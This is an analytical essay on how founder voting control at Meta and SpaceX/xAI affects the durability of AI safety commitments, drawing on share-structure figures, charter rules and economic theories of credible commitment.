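# Founder voting control and sudden policy reversals at AI developers

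## Founder control, safety promises and the companies in question

A founder has voting control when he holds enough votes to choose the company's board of directors, so that nobody can remove him against his will. Two large AI developers, Meta and xAI, are controlled by such a founder. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI and the social network X. Both developers have published rules on what their services allow and documents on how they will deal with dangerous capabilities in their models. Most of these statements are voluntary, which raises the question of how far anyone can rely on a company's promise if one person can change its policy alone.

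Even in an ordinary listed company, the chief executive can usually rewrite a content policy without asking the shareholders, but risks dismissal by the board if the change goes badly. A controlling founder has much less reason to fear dismissal. But companies without a controlling founder also break promises, so a list of broken promises at Meta and xAI would prove little by itself. Assessing the role of founder control also requires knowing who made each decision, how they made it, and what other developers did under similar pressure.

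### Meta, X, xAI and SpaceX

Zuckerberg started Meta, then called Facebook, in 2004 and has run it ever since. The company went public in 2012 and took its current name in 2021. It operates Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and it develops AI models, including the Llama family, and a chatbot called Meta AI.

The company Musk controls has changed form several times. He bought X rather than founding it, paying $44 billion for what was then Twitter, a listed company with thousands of shareholders. Robison (2022), in *Elon Musk’s acquisition of Twitter appears to have closed*, dated the closing to 27 October 2022 and gave the price as $54.20 a share. Twitter notified the New York Stock Exchange the same day, and the exchange suspended trading before the market opened the next morning. From then on the network had no public shareholders or share price. Musk renamed it X in July 2023.

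Musk had meanwhile founded xAI as a separate company in March 2023. xAI released its chatbot, Grok, that November and built it into X. On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X with its own shares, and on 2 February 2026 xAI was itself bought by SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Musk founded in 2002. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) put the price of X in the earlier deal at $33 billion. Both SpaceX and xAI were still private companies when they combined, but Musk did not own all of either. Gerut also reports that the carmaker Tesla disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI in January 2026, just before the merger. Outside investors had put a good deal of money into xAI but had very little say over it.

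SpaceX then went public. Its shares began trading on 12 June 2026, and the sale raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Until then, X had been privately owned since October 2022, and xAI since its founding. Both have since been parts of a listed company.

Outsiders can learn more about SpaceX since its listing, because it now has to file audited annual accounts and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. Musk kept control of the company, with about 82% of the votes. Fortune (2026) reported that he can be removed only by a vote of shares that he controls.

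SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, restates the company's earlier results to include those of xAI and X. A buyer normally adds a new business to its accounts only from the day of the purchase, but SpaceX included earlier results because the two mergers took place between entities "under common control". The same man controlled the buyer and the seller each time, so neither merger brought in a new owner who might have held the old management to its promises or released it from them.

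According to the restated accounts, the AI business, which includes X, had $12.7 billion of capital spending in 2025, compared with about $8 billion for the rocket and satellite internet businesses combined. A change of policy at xAI can reach all users of X and Grok at once. The two services together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, about 117 million of whom used Grok's AI features.

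The glossary of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines "xAI" as the holding company and its subsidiaries, which include X. The AI unit became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceXSI in October. Most of the decisions at issue date from the years when Grok's developer was called xAI, and that is still the clearest name for it in any period. The clearest names for the social network are Twitter before July 2023 and X from then on.

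### What counts as a promise, and as a reversal

A commitment is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something, made so that others can rely on it. A parent may rely on one when deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot, and a legislator may rely on one when deciding whether a law is needed.

Much of what companies publish is too vague for outsiders to check. SpaceX's prospectus describes Grok as a "truth-seeking" model and defines truth seeking as the relentless pursuit of what is objectively true. Nobody outside the company could tell when it had stopped pursuing that aim. By contrast, anyone could check whether a company had kept a promise to publish test results with every new model.

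The same prospectus also contains a much firmer promise. Musk agreed with the banks handling the sale to keep his shares for 366 days, with a few exceptions such as gifts and transfers for estate planning. To sell earlier, he needs the written consent of Goldman Sachs, acting for the banks. This makes Goldman Sachs a veto holder, meaning a person or body that must consent before the terms can change. Content rules and safety documents seldom have a veto holder, so the company that writes them can usually change them on its own.

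A reversal is a change that drops, weakens or contradicts an earlier commitment or published policy. A weakened commitment is often harder to spot than a dropped one, because a company can replace "we will not release" with "we will consider whether to release" and leave the rest of the document unchanged. A company contradicts a commitment when it acts against it without changing the text.

A reversal is not necessarily wrong, so the number of reversals does not measure misconduct. The old policy may have been a mistake, circumstances may have changed, and many policies include a clause that lets the company revise them. However, a parent who relied on the old rule is in much the same position whether or not the change was justified.

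Two further terms, which are easily confused, describe how a reversal came about. A decision is unilateral if one person made it without needing anyone else's consent, and undeliberated if the company made it without the review, consultation or notice that its own procedure provides for. A founder who hears objections for six months and then overrules them all has acted unilaterally, but after plenty of deliberation. If a committee approves a product before the safety tests are finished, its decision is undeliberated but not unilateral.

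Under these definitions, a controlling founder's decision is unilateral even if the whole board supports it, provided he did not need that support. A change his subordinates make without asking him is not his unilateral decision, even if he had the power to stop it. Deliberation is measured against the company's own procedure, which makes companies with almost no procedure look better, because a developer with no review process cannot skip one. In such cases, the lack of a process is what should be recorded.

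Durability is how likely a commitment is to survive once keeping it goes against the interests or wishes of those in charge. A promise not to build something that nobody wants to build may last for decades without showing what the company would do under pressure. The informative cases are those in which a competitor, a government, the prospect of revenue or the founder's change of mind gave the company a reason to break its promise. There are few such cases, and those in which a company quietly kept its word get less coverage than those in which it didn't, so the public record probably makes promises look somewhat less durable than they are.

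### System prompts, safety frameworks and open weights

How easily a company can go back on a promise depends partly on what the promise is about. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation with a chatbot, and it influences the model's answers. To change habits the model acquired in training, a developer has to train it further, which takes computing power and a team of engineers. But one person with the right access can edit the system prompt in minutes, and the effect shows in the next conversation. Users may have no way to tell what has changed unless the company publishes the text.

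A safety framework is a document a developer publishes on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons. It typically describes the tests the developer will run, the results that would count as dangerous, and the precautions that would follow. A company can replace its framework by publishing a new version, but readers who kept the old one can compare the two, which they cannot do when a company edits a hidden system prompt.

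Open weights are a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, released for anyone to download and run. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them, so a release is about as durable as anything in this field. A promise to release the next model in the same way is as easy to drop as any other. A founder who turns against openness can withhold the weights of future models but can do little about earlier releases, even if he comes to think they were dangerous.

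### Judging a founder's part in a reversal

Reversals at different companies can be compared by what the company had promised, who decided to change it, which normal step the company skipped, and how long the new policy lasted.

The wording of the original promise comes first because critics later tend to overstate it, and a company cannot break a promise it never made. Asking who decided separates the founder's own choices from what his staff did in his absence or because they guessed he would like it. Skipped steps can be hard to establish from outside, since few companies publish their internal procedures in full, and the best evidence is often a complaint from the people whose review was skipped. How long the new policy lasts can help show the limits of the founder's power. If a company withdraws a change within days, a regulator or an advertiser may have forced it to, or the founder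 may have changed his mind after seeing the results. If a change stands for years, perhaps nobody could undo it, or perhaps nobody with influence wanted to.

Who made the decision is usually the hardest question to answer, and the evidence comes in three grades. The best is the founder's own public statement or a document that shows the founder's decision. The second is accounts by staff or by people in litigation with the company. They may have witnessed the decision, but they may also have a grievance or a financial stake, so it is reasonable to give more weight to testimony under oath or to several independent accounts that agree. The weakest is inference from timing. If the founder complained on Monday and the policy changed on Wednesday, the founder may have changed it, or the change may have been in preparation for months.

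The latest renaming of xAI put no promise at stake, but it shows how a single event can involve different grades of evidence. *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Musk posted on 4 October that he would make the change. The post is evidence of the best grade that he backed it. His reason is a little less certain. President Trump had been pressing for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and both Reuters and Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, presented the new name as a response. The timing makes that very plausible, and Musk's remarks that day that "SI" was the better term also support it.

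It is harder to tell how much thought went into the name change. Musk was replying to an X user who had asked for the new name, so it looks as if he decided on the spot. But the company applied for the trademark the same day, which could mean either that its legal department worked very quickly or that the change was already planned. Only someone inside the company could say which, and their account would be evidence of the middle grade.

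The grades apply to the founder's part in a reversal, not to whether it took place. A company may announce a new policy on its own website while the founder's role in the change remains guesswork. Voting control alone doesn't show that a founder made the decision or wanted it, even if he could have prevented it, because large companies make many decisions that their founders never hear about. He may well still bear responsibility for whatever his company does.

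## How share rules keep Zuckerberg and Musk in charge

At most listed companies each share carries one vote, so a founder who wants most of the votes has to own most of the company. Dual-class shares let him hold most of the votes without owning most of the company. The company sells one class of shares to the public, and he keeps a second class with more votes, usually ten per share. Meta and SpaceX both have this structure and call the public's one-vote shares Class A and the ten-vote shares Class B.

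A founder whose Class B shares carry ten votes each can control a company while owning less than a tenth of it. If he holds every Class B share and they make up one eleventh of all shares, or about 9.1%, he has exactly as many votes as all the other shareholders combined, who get one vote per share. One more share gives him a majority.

### Counting the votes at Meta

Shareholders holding 1,758,006,749 Class A shares and 342,307,492 Class B shares took part in Meta's annual meeting on 27 May 2026, directly or by proxy, according to the company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), published two days later. Each Class B share carries ten votes, so the Class B shares had 3,423,074,920 votes, almost twice as many as the Class A shares, despite being only about a fifth as numerous.

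The shares present at the meeting carried about 5.18 billion votes, or 92.19% of all Meta's votes. Nearly all the missing votes belonged to Class A holders who didn't take part. The Class B shares present had about 61% of all Meta's votes and 66% of the votes at the meeting. A proposal backed by every Class A share present and no Class B share would have received about 34% of the votes at the meeting and failed. Full turnout would have raised that only to 39%.

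Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before the meeting, shows that Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the Class B shares and 60.8% of the votes on 1 April 2026. His shares made up only about 13.5% of the total. Secondary sources put his voting power between 58% and 61%.

Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them. Based on the April figures, Zuckerberg could also sell about 110 million shares, nearly a third of his holding, before his share of the votes fell to half.

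### How Meta's other shareholders voted

Shareholders put ten proposals on Meta's 2026 ballot, and all ten failed. Meta publishes only the overall totals, but these are enough to estimate how everyone except Zuckerberg voted. His shares carried about 3.42 billion votes. No proposal got more than 1.35 billion votes in favour, and very few shareholders abstained, so he must have voted against all ten unless he split his votes. Subtracting his 3.42 billion from the votes against each proposal gives an estimate of how many votes other shareholders cast against it.

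| Proposal | Support among all votes cast | Estimated support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27% | 87% |
| Equal voting rights for all shares | 26% | 85% |
| Publication of voting results by share class | 20% | 65% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10% | 33% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |
| Report on linking executive pay to child safety | 3% | 11% |

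The percentages leave out abstentions and shares whose owners gave their brokers no instructions.

The other shareholders overwhelmingly wanted equal voting rights. They also wanted Meta to publish vote results by share class, which would have made this kind of estimate unnecessary. Meta's board had recommended voting against both proposals. It argued that the share structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term, and that Meta already discloses enough about who owns its shares.

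Zuckerberg's extra votes did not decide the outcome of either AI proposal. If every share at the meeting had carried one vote, including his, the proposal for equal voting would have passed with about 70% and the one on publishing results with about 53%, but both AI proposals would still have lost heavily. Two thirds of the other shareholders' votes went against the report on AI data, and nearly four fifths went against the chatbot assessment. Some investors may have voted no because they accepted the board's argument that Meta's existing reviews were adequate, without necessarily endorsing the company's conduct. Still, the votes give little reason to think that ordinary shareholders, given the power, would have forced Meta to be more careful with AI.

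Assuming Zuckerberg voted for himself, about 79% of the other votes supported his re-election as a director. Many investors apparently wanted the power to remove him but did not want to use it. Assuming he also voted for John Elkann, chief executive of the investment company Exor, about 55% of the other votes opposed Elkann's re-election, and Elkann kept his seat because of Zuckerberg's support.

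Shareholder proposals in the United States are usually not binding on the board, even when they pass. At a company without a controlling shareholder, directors who ignore a proposal backed by a large majority risk losing their seats at the next election. Meta's directors also face election every year, but Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so other shareholders cannot remove them without his support.

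### SpaceX's charter

Musk's position at SpaceX is stronger than Zuckerberg's at Meta, only partly because of the number of votes he holds. SpaceX's charter, its founding legal document, also contains several protections, any one of which would make him hard to remove.

SpaceX has the same ten-to-one rule. Sources disagree on how many votes this gives Musk, mainly because they used different drafts and counted different shares. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put the figure at about 79% in April, before the company had fixed the terms of the sale. Semafor reported 85%, which is close to the figures in SpaceX's ownership table of 85.1% before the sale and 84.4% after it. Those figures include 350 million shares that Musk could acquire by using options. Fortune (2026) used the 82.4% figure from the 3 June prospectus,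 which leaves the options out.

The final prospectus, filed on 12 June, also gives 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks used their right to buy extra shares, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). The sale raised the $85.7 billion that SpaceX had projected for that case, so the banks did buy the extra shares, and the correct figure at the time of the listing is 82.3%.

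Some of Musk's votes come from shares he has not yet earned. He can already vote 1.3 billion Class B shares, which carry about a fifth of all the votes in SpaceX. They will become fully his only if the company meets performance and other conditions. Many of them presumably belong to an award, described by Semafor, that gives Musk a billion shares if SpaceX settles a million people on Mars. Without the unearned shares, he would still have had about 78% of the votes.

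The charter lets Class B holders, voting on their own, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. Class A and Class B holders elect the other three together, but Musk has most of the combined votes, so he chooses those as well.

Musk has 82% of the votes, but the 51% rule would matter if he sold shares. It applies as long as a single Class B share exists, however few votes the class has by then. Musk needs only to keep more Class B shares than all the other Class B holders combined, who had about 477 million at the listing. He could in principle sell all his Class A shares and about 90% of his Class B shares, keep less than 4% of the company, and still choose most of the board. Zuckerberg would lose his voting majority at Meta long before he sold that much of his stake.

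The charter also makes Musk hard to dismiss. A board can normally fire the chief executive it appoints. At SpaceX, removing Musk as chief executive, chairman or director takes a majority of the Class B votes, and he holds 91.6% of the Class B shares, so the other seven directors could not dismiss him even if they all agreed. Musk has enough votes on his own to dismiss any of them, and he can do it without a meeting because the charter lets shareholders with enough votes act by signing a written consent, without prior notice.

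Musk's control of SpaceX may outlast him because Class B shares keep their extra votes when they pass to family members or certain trusts. The shares lose those votes when sold to an outsider. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and entities that the charter permits.

SpaceX, which is listed on Nasdaq, counts as a controlled company under the exchange's rules because one person holds more than half the votes for directors. Controlled companies do not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for pay and nominations. SpaceX classes five of its eight directors as independent, which is a majority, but it uses the exemption for the committee that recommends directors and sets executives' pay. One of the committee's three members, Antonio Gracias, is not on SpaceX's list of independent directors and also sits on the boards of two other Musk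 companies, Neuralink and The Boring Company.

At Meta, eleven of the twelve directors elected in 2026 count as independent, as do all the members of the committee that handles pay and nominations. But exchange rules on independence mainly concern a director's ties to the company and its managers, so a director can count as independent even if Zuckerberg's votes put them on the board.

### Lawsuits and proposals at SpaceX

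Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder may still try to sue. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors or officers on the company's behalf, typically because the board will not sue its own members. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, allows listed companies to reserve such suits for large shareholders. SpaceX chose the highest threshold the law permits, 3% of its shares, which was worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold, but only very large institutions are likely to succeed.

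A shareholder who gets that far must still overcome Texas law's presumption that directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interest. The shareholder must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers, so showing carelessness is not enough. A founder who cost the company a great deal of money by changing a chatbot's rules on impulse would probably be safe from such a suit unless he also knowingly broke the law.

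SpaceX's bylaws send shareholder disputes to a specialised Texas business court, or to private arbitration if another court refuses to transfer the case there. Shareholders give up the right to a jury and cannot bring class actions, in which many small investors share the cost of one case. The company acknowledges that parts of these rules are untested, especially for claims under federal securities law.

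Shareholder proposals face a similar barrier. American investors with a few thousand dollars in shares have usually been able to get a proposal onto a company's ballot. At SpaceX they need 3% of the voting shares, held for at least six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Everyone except Musk has less than 18% between them, so a shareholder with a proposal criticising his AI policy would have to solicit Musk himself. Investors at Meta were able to put their complaints on record in 2026, although they lost all ten of their votes.

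### X and xAI as private companies

Much less is known about how Musk's control worked before the listing, because private companies publish little. When he bought Twitter in October 2022, the existing directors left and he became the sole director, so no other board member could object to a new content rule or block it.

Musk's voting stake in xAI was not public. The best evidence of it is that SpaceX's restated accounts treat SpaceX and xAI as having been under "common control", which in American accounting normally means that one holder had more than half the votes in each company. This supports the conclusion that Musk controlled xAI, but does not show his exact share of the votes.

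xAI did begin with one legal commitment that X never had. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company that adopts a social purpose alongside profit and whose directors have to take that purpose into account. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, with no public announcement. For more than a year, outsiders could easily have believed that the commitment was still in force.

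How much they lost is debatable, because the duty to consider a public benefit is vague and generally only shareholders and directors can sue to enforce it. At a company with a controlling founder, that leaves enforcement largely to him and people he chose. Still, xAI's public-benefit status was a published commitment, so dropping it was a reversal. Musk's role has to be inferred. A company normally needs its shareholders' approval to change its legal form, so it is very unlikely that xAI did so against his wishes, but he may not have proposed the change.

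### Giving orders and keeping the job

These rules have little to do with how a company changes a chatbot. Any chief executive has the operational power to tell engineers to rewrite a system prompt or launch a product before its tests are complete, and staff will usually obey him whether he has 82% of the votes or none. A controlling founder can also have this power without being chief executive. Musk continued to direct X's products and technology while Linda Yaccarino was its chief executive from June 2023 to July 2025.

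Voting control protects a founder whose order turns out badly. Meta's board could legally dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then replace the directors no later than the next annual meeting. SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Musk. Both men can therefore make more mistakes than other executives without losing their jobs, including mistakes their boards warned them against.

The directors know this too, and they may object less often or less firmly than they would elsewhere. That is plausible but hard to document, because board discussions are private and unspoken objections leave no record.

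A founder can be protected by more than voting control, because a board with the power to fire him may think the company would collapse without him. SpaceX told investors that it was "highly dependent" on Musk, that losing him could disrupt its management and strategy, and that it had no insurance against his death. It also warned that he does not work for SpaceX full time, since he runs Tesla and has roles at other companies. Investors who believe SpaceX depends on Musk this much might want to keep him even if all shares had equal votes, much as most of Meta's other shareholders wanted to keep Zuckerberg.

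SpaceX also listed Grok's "Spicy" mode for images and "Unhinged" mode for voice conversations among the business risks in its prospectus. It told investors that these modes carry heightened risks of explicit content, misinformation and sexual or exploitative images of people who had not consented. It also disclosed investigations and lawsuits over allegations that people had used its AI products to make such images, including sexualised images of children. SpaceX still offered both modes when it filed the prospectus.

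Warnings like these mainly protect the company, because an investor who has read them will find it harder to claim later that SpaceX hid the danger. They also show that SpaceX knew about the risks by June 2026, so nobody there could cite ignorance as the reason it continued to offer these modes. They do not show whether Musk personally approved either mode.

SpaceX added that it was still setting up a management team for its AI business, which had hundreds of millions of users, along with controls and procedures suited to a larger organisation. It said many of these steps were unfinished.

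### The dispute over dual-class shares

Legal scholars have argued about dual-class shares for decades, mostly over whether they are good for investors. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel (2017) accept for the sake of argument that a founder's control may be worth having when a company goes public, because the founder may understand the business better than anyone else. But they argue that this advantage tends to shrink as the founder ages and the industry changes, while the costs tend to grow. Founders often sell shares while keeping control, so they bear less and less of the loss from their mistakes.

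A founder also has a reason to keep control after it has stopped being useful to the company. If equal voting would make the company worth more, he would gain only in proportion to his shares but lose all the private benefits of control. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose that unequal votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them.

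Meta went public in 2012, so a ten-year limit would have expired in 2022 and a fifteen-year limit would expire in 2027. Among other shareholders, 85% supported equal voting, which suggests that an extension would fail. That vote is imperfect evidence of what is good for the company, though, because Class A holders would gain power from the change without giving anything up.

Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani (2016) defend founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*. A founder may believe in a strategy that will pay off but be unable to prove it to investors, who see only the spending and the delays. If they can remove him, they may do so just before the strategy succeeds. Control lets him carry on, and if he is right, all shareholders profit in proportion to their holdings. Goshen and Hamdani therefore argue that a founder may want control for reasons other than enriching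 himself at investors' expense. They recognise that he may abuse that control, and they see corporate law as a trade-off between his freedom to pursue his vision and investors' need for protection.

Both founders fit this description fairly well. Meta attributed 18% of its 2025 costs, about $21 billion, to Reality Labs, its virtual-reality and smart-glasses division. A chief executive who had to worry about losing his job might have cut that budget years ago. SpaceX plans to build data centres in orbit and a city on Mars, and it told investors that it may choose long-term projects over ones with better short-term returns. People who bought the shares knew this, and many probably bought them because of it.

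Large investors still objected to SpaceX's terms. Shortly before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors, an American association whose members include many public pension funds, wrote to the company criticising both the ten-to-one votes and the right of Class B holders to choose 51% of the board while even one Class B share remains (CII, 2026). The council has long favoured equal votes, and where companies refuse, it wants unequal ones to expire within seven years of a listing. Many pension funds track a market index and cannot easily avoid a company as large as SpaceX, so the argument that unhappy investors can simply buy something else is rather weak for them.

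This criticism applies to the two founders in different ways. Zuckerberg owns about 13.5% of Meta's shares, so other people bear most of the loss when he makes an expensive mistake. Musk held about 46% of SpaceX's shares at the listing, including those he had not yet earned, so he would lose a great deal himself. But his position is much more secure than Zuckerberg's, and he could sell most of his stake without giving up control. The concern that founders keep power while reducing their own risk already applies to Meta, and SpaceX's charter would allow the same on a larger scale.

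The argument that founders need control to pursue a long-term vision is more convincing for some decisions than for others. Rockets and virtual-reality headsets take many years to develop, and a founder may well need protection from impatient investors in the meantime. A change to a content rule or a chatbot's instructions takes effect almost at once, and users may notice the results within days. Share rules apply equally to both kinds of decision, so the control that protects a founder's long-term projects also protects his sudden decisions.

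Both sides of the debate focus mainly on shareholders. Founder control could make investors richer but leave users worse off, for instance if a company made more money by dropping a safety promise. Equal voting rights would not necessarily help users either, since the new majority might be just as interested in the profit.

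## Why control by one person could make a promise easier to drop

Someone who is free to do as he likes next year will struggle to convince people today that he will do one particular thing. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that negotiators can therefore gain by giving up some of their freedom, provided the other side can see that they have. His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he just announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe him. But suppose he first makes an enforceable bet with a third person that will lose him $5,000 if he pays more than that. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 including the lost bet, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

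The bet gives the seller a reason to believe the buyer without having to trust the buyer's honesty. People who rely on a company's promise need a similar reason. The company should lose something by breaking the promise, or need the consent of someone likely to refuse. Schelling also pointed out that the seller could pay the person who took the bet to cancel it, so the commitment holds only if that person refuses. A controlling founder who announces a policy can usually release himself from it.

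Another buyer in the essay is an agent whose board has authorised him to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, so he cannot offer more. Ordinary chief executives can use a similar defence by telling a government or a business partner that the board would never approve a request. It is less convincing from Zuckerberg or Musk, who can remove directors who disagree with them.

A founder can still pledge his reputation, which Schelling considered a powerful means of commitment and sometimes the only one. This works only if people know both what he promised and what he did. If a company promises that its chatbot will be politically neutral and then breaks that promise by editing a hidden system prompt, its reputation may not suffer. Vague wording also weakens the pledge, because a founder who wants to back out can reinterpret what he said.

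### Promises that become costly to keep

People can break a promise even if they made it honestly and their goals haven't changed. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can announce the best possible plan and later get a better result by abandoning it. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it wants people to believe that it won't pay for dams there. But once the houses exist, building the dams is better than letting the houses flood. People foresee this, so they build there anyway.

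A safety promise can run into the same problem. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that fails a certain test. The promise may quickly reassure customers, attract researchers and persuade legislators that they need not act. Two years later, the developer has spent several billion dollars on a model that narrowly fails. It has already gained much of the benefit of the promise, and it cannot recover the money by withholding the model. Its managers may care about safety as much as they did at the start and still decide to release the model.

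Kydland and Prescott wrote that choosing better policymakers would not solve the problem, because it did not come from policymakers being "stupid or evil". They recommended simple rules, so that departures would be obvious, and procedures that made the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress could set monetary and fiscal rules by law, with a two-year delay before new rules took effect. An AI developer could similarly announce that any weakening of its safety framework will take effect only after six months. But a founder who can change the framework alone can also abolish the delay, unless it is in a contract or other legal document that can't be amended without someone else's consent.

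Companies without a controlling founder face the same temptation. If all the directors mainly want the company to make money, they will all see the same reason to release the model, and requiring several of them to agree will not help much. Protecting the promise requires at least one veto holder who would lose something if the company broke it.

### The English Crown and its lenders

North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) describes such a veto holder in seventeenth-century England. The Stuart kings obtained most of their loans by threat and repaid them unpredictably. A one-year loan raised £111,891 in 1604–05, and the Crown still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. Because the king could rewrite a loan's terms himself, few people would lend to him willingly.

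After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements. Parliament represented people with wealth to protect, so it had good reason to refuse if the king wanted to default. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years, and North and Weingast attribute the increase to lenders' greater trust.

A ruler who expects to borrow again has some reason to repay, but North and Weingast explain that this often isn't enough, because a king who may lose a war, and his throne with it, cares much less about next year's loans. They therefore see institutions as a supplement to reputation, needed when reputation fails. An AI developer that expects the next year to decide whether it can keep up with its competitors is in a similar position, and may care least about its reputation when its promises are hardest to keep.

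Later scholars have disputed parts of this history, arguing that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates on government debt did not fall sharply afterwards. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports these objections but defends the revolution's importance on the basis of different reforms. *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) argues that additional vetoes can make a government's promises more credible, depending on how society's interests divide. A veto gives lenders little protection if its holders would also gain from a default.

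The same qualification applies to companies. Even an independent board is a rather poor equivalent of Parliament, because shareholders elect the directors, while most of the people who rely on a safety promise are users or members of the public with no vote.

### How many people have to agree

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, worked out more generally how the need for consent affects policy. He compared governments, and his "veto players" correspond to veto holders in a company. His argument is easiest to follow on a map where every point is a possible policy. Each person has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it, so they will accept a new policy only if it is nearer to that point than the present policy is. The policies they would accept lie inside a circle around their favourite point, with the present policy on its edge.

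A person who decides alone can move policy to the centre of his circle, which is the policy he likes best. If two people must agree, they can move it only to a point where their circles overlap, which is a policy they both prefer to the current one. Requiring a third person's consent can shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged, so adding veto holders never makes policy easier to change. The overlap also shrinks as two people's favourite policies move further apart along the same line. If a director's favourite policy is the same as the founder's, their circles are identical, and requiring the director's consent doesn't limit the founder any further.

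When a single decision maker changes his mind, the policy changes too. When three people must agree, one of them can change his mind completely without any effect, because the other two still prefer the present policy to anything he would now accept. Having fewer veto holders makes policy easier to change, but it doesn't make anyone want to change it, so a founder with fixed opinions could keep the same rules for decades.

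Tsebelis does not claim that stable policy is better. Whether people want a policy to be hard to change depends on whether they like it. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its safety rules should be able to fix it quickly, and a founder with full control may do that faster than a divided board.

### A worked example

In a simple model of how much veto holders might matter, a company can drop a promise only if *n* people all agree. Each year, each person agrees with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree in a given year is *q*ⁿ, so the promise survives *T* years with probability (1 − *q*ⁿ)ᵀ.

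The table covers five years and uses an assumed *q* of 30%. Nobody has measured *q*, and it would vary from one promise to another. In the last three rows, the other two veto holders follow the founder in some years and decide independently in the rest.

| Who must agree | Chance of dropping the promise each year | Chance that it lasts five years |
|---|---|---|
| The founder alone | 30% | 17% |
| Two independent people | 9% | 62% |
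| Three independent people | 2.7% | 87% |
| Three people, two of whom follow the founder in 20% of years | 8.2% | 65% |
| Three people, two of whom follow the founder in 50% of years | 16.4% | 41% |
| Three people, two of whom follow the founder in 80% of years | 24.5% | 24% |

Adding one independent person who can veto a reversal raises the promise's chance of lasting five years from 17% to 62%. Adding a second has a smaller effect, raising it to 87%.

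This protection shrinks quickly when the other veto holders defer to the founder. If the other two follow him in only one year out of five, three veto holders protect the promise about as well as two independent ones. If they follow him in four years out of five, the promise has a 24% chance of surviving, not much better than if he decided alone. A board that a founder appoints may therefore add little protection, even when the company's rules require its consent. Directors who aren't timid may still follow him because he chose people who think as he does.

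Directors can also reach the same decision without deferring to anyone. If a competitor releases a much better model, three independent people may all conclude in the same month that their company can no longer keep its promise. This changes the calculation just as it would if two of them had followed the third. The 87% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for companies without a controlling founder as well.

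### When investors want the promise dropped

Founder control can also help protect safety promises from investors, which the model has so far left out. Keeping these promises can cost a company money, and investors who dislike the cost may be able to replace the directors who insist on keeping them. A controlling founder can ignore those investors. Goshen and Hamdani's defence of founder control concerns business strategy, but it could apply equally well to a founder who wants to develop AI cautiously even though doing so is unprofitable.

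Suppose investors at a company without a controlling founder force it to drop the promise with probability *r* each year, whatever its three independent veto holders want. The promise then survives a year with probability (1 − *r*) × 0.973, compared with 0.7 for the lone founder's promise. The two probabilities are equal when *r* is about 28%. If *r* is higher, the founder's promise lasts longer on average.

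A 28% chance each year would mean a successful investor revolt every three or four years, which seems high for most promises. It is more plausible for a promise that costs billions of dollars while competitors are gaining customers. If the founder strongly believes in the promise and has only a 5% chance of dropping it each year, it has a 77% chance of lasting five years. In that case, a 2.4% annual chance of a successful investor revolt is enough to make the other company's promise less durable.

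This makes the average founder a poor guide to any particular one. If half of all founders had a 5% chance of dropping a promise each year and the other half had a 55% chance, the average would be 30%. About 40% of all their promises would last five years, compared with 17% if every founder had a 30% chance of dropping one each year. Nearly all the promises that lasted would come from the first group. Anyone relying on a promise would want to know which group the founder belonged to, but that may be hard to tell before the promise becomes hard to keep.

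Even a steady founder may change or leave. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, make this point to investors who see Musk's freedom as an advantage. They ask how anyone can be sure that Musk, who is 54, will still be a suitable leader at 74 or 84. They add that the prospectus does not name the heirs or trustees who would presumably take control after him. Their concern is the value of the shares, but users have a similar problem, because a successor who does not share the founder's convictions may drop a promise that depended on them.

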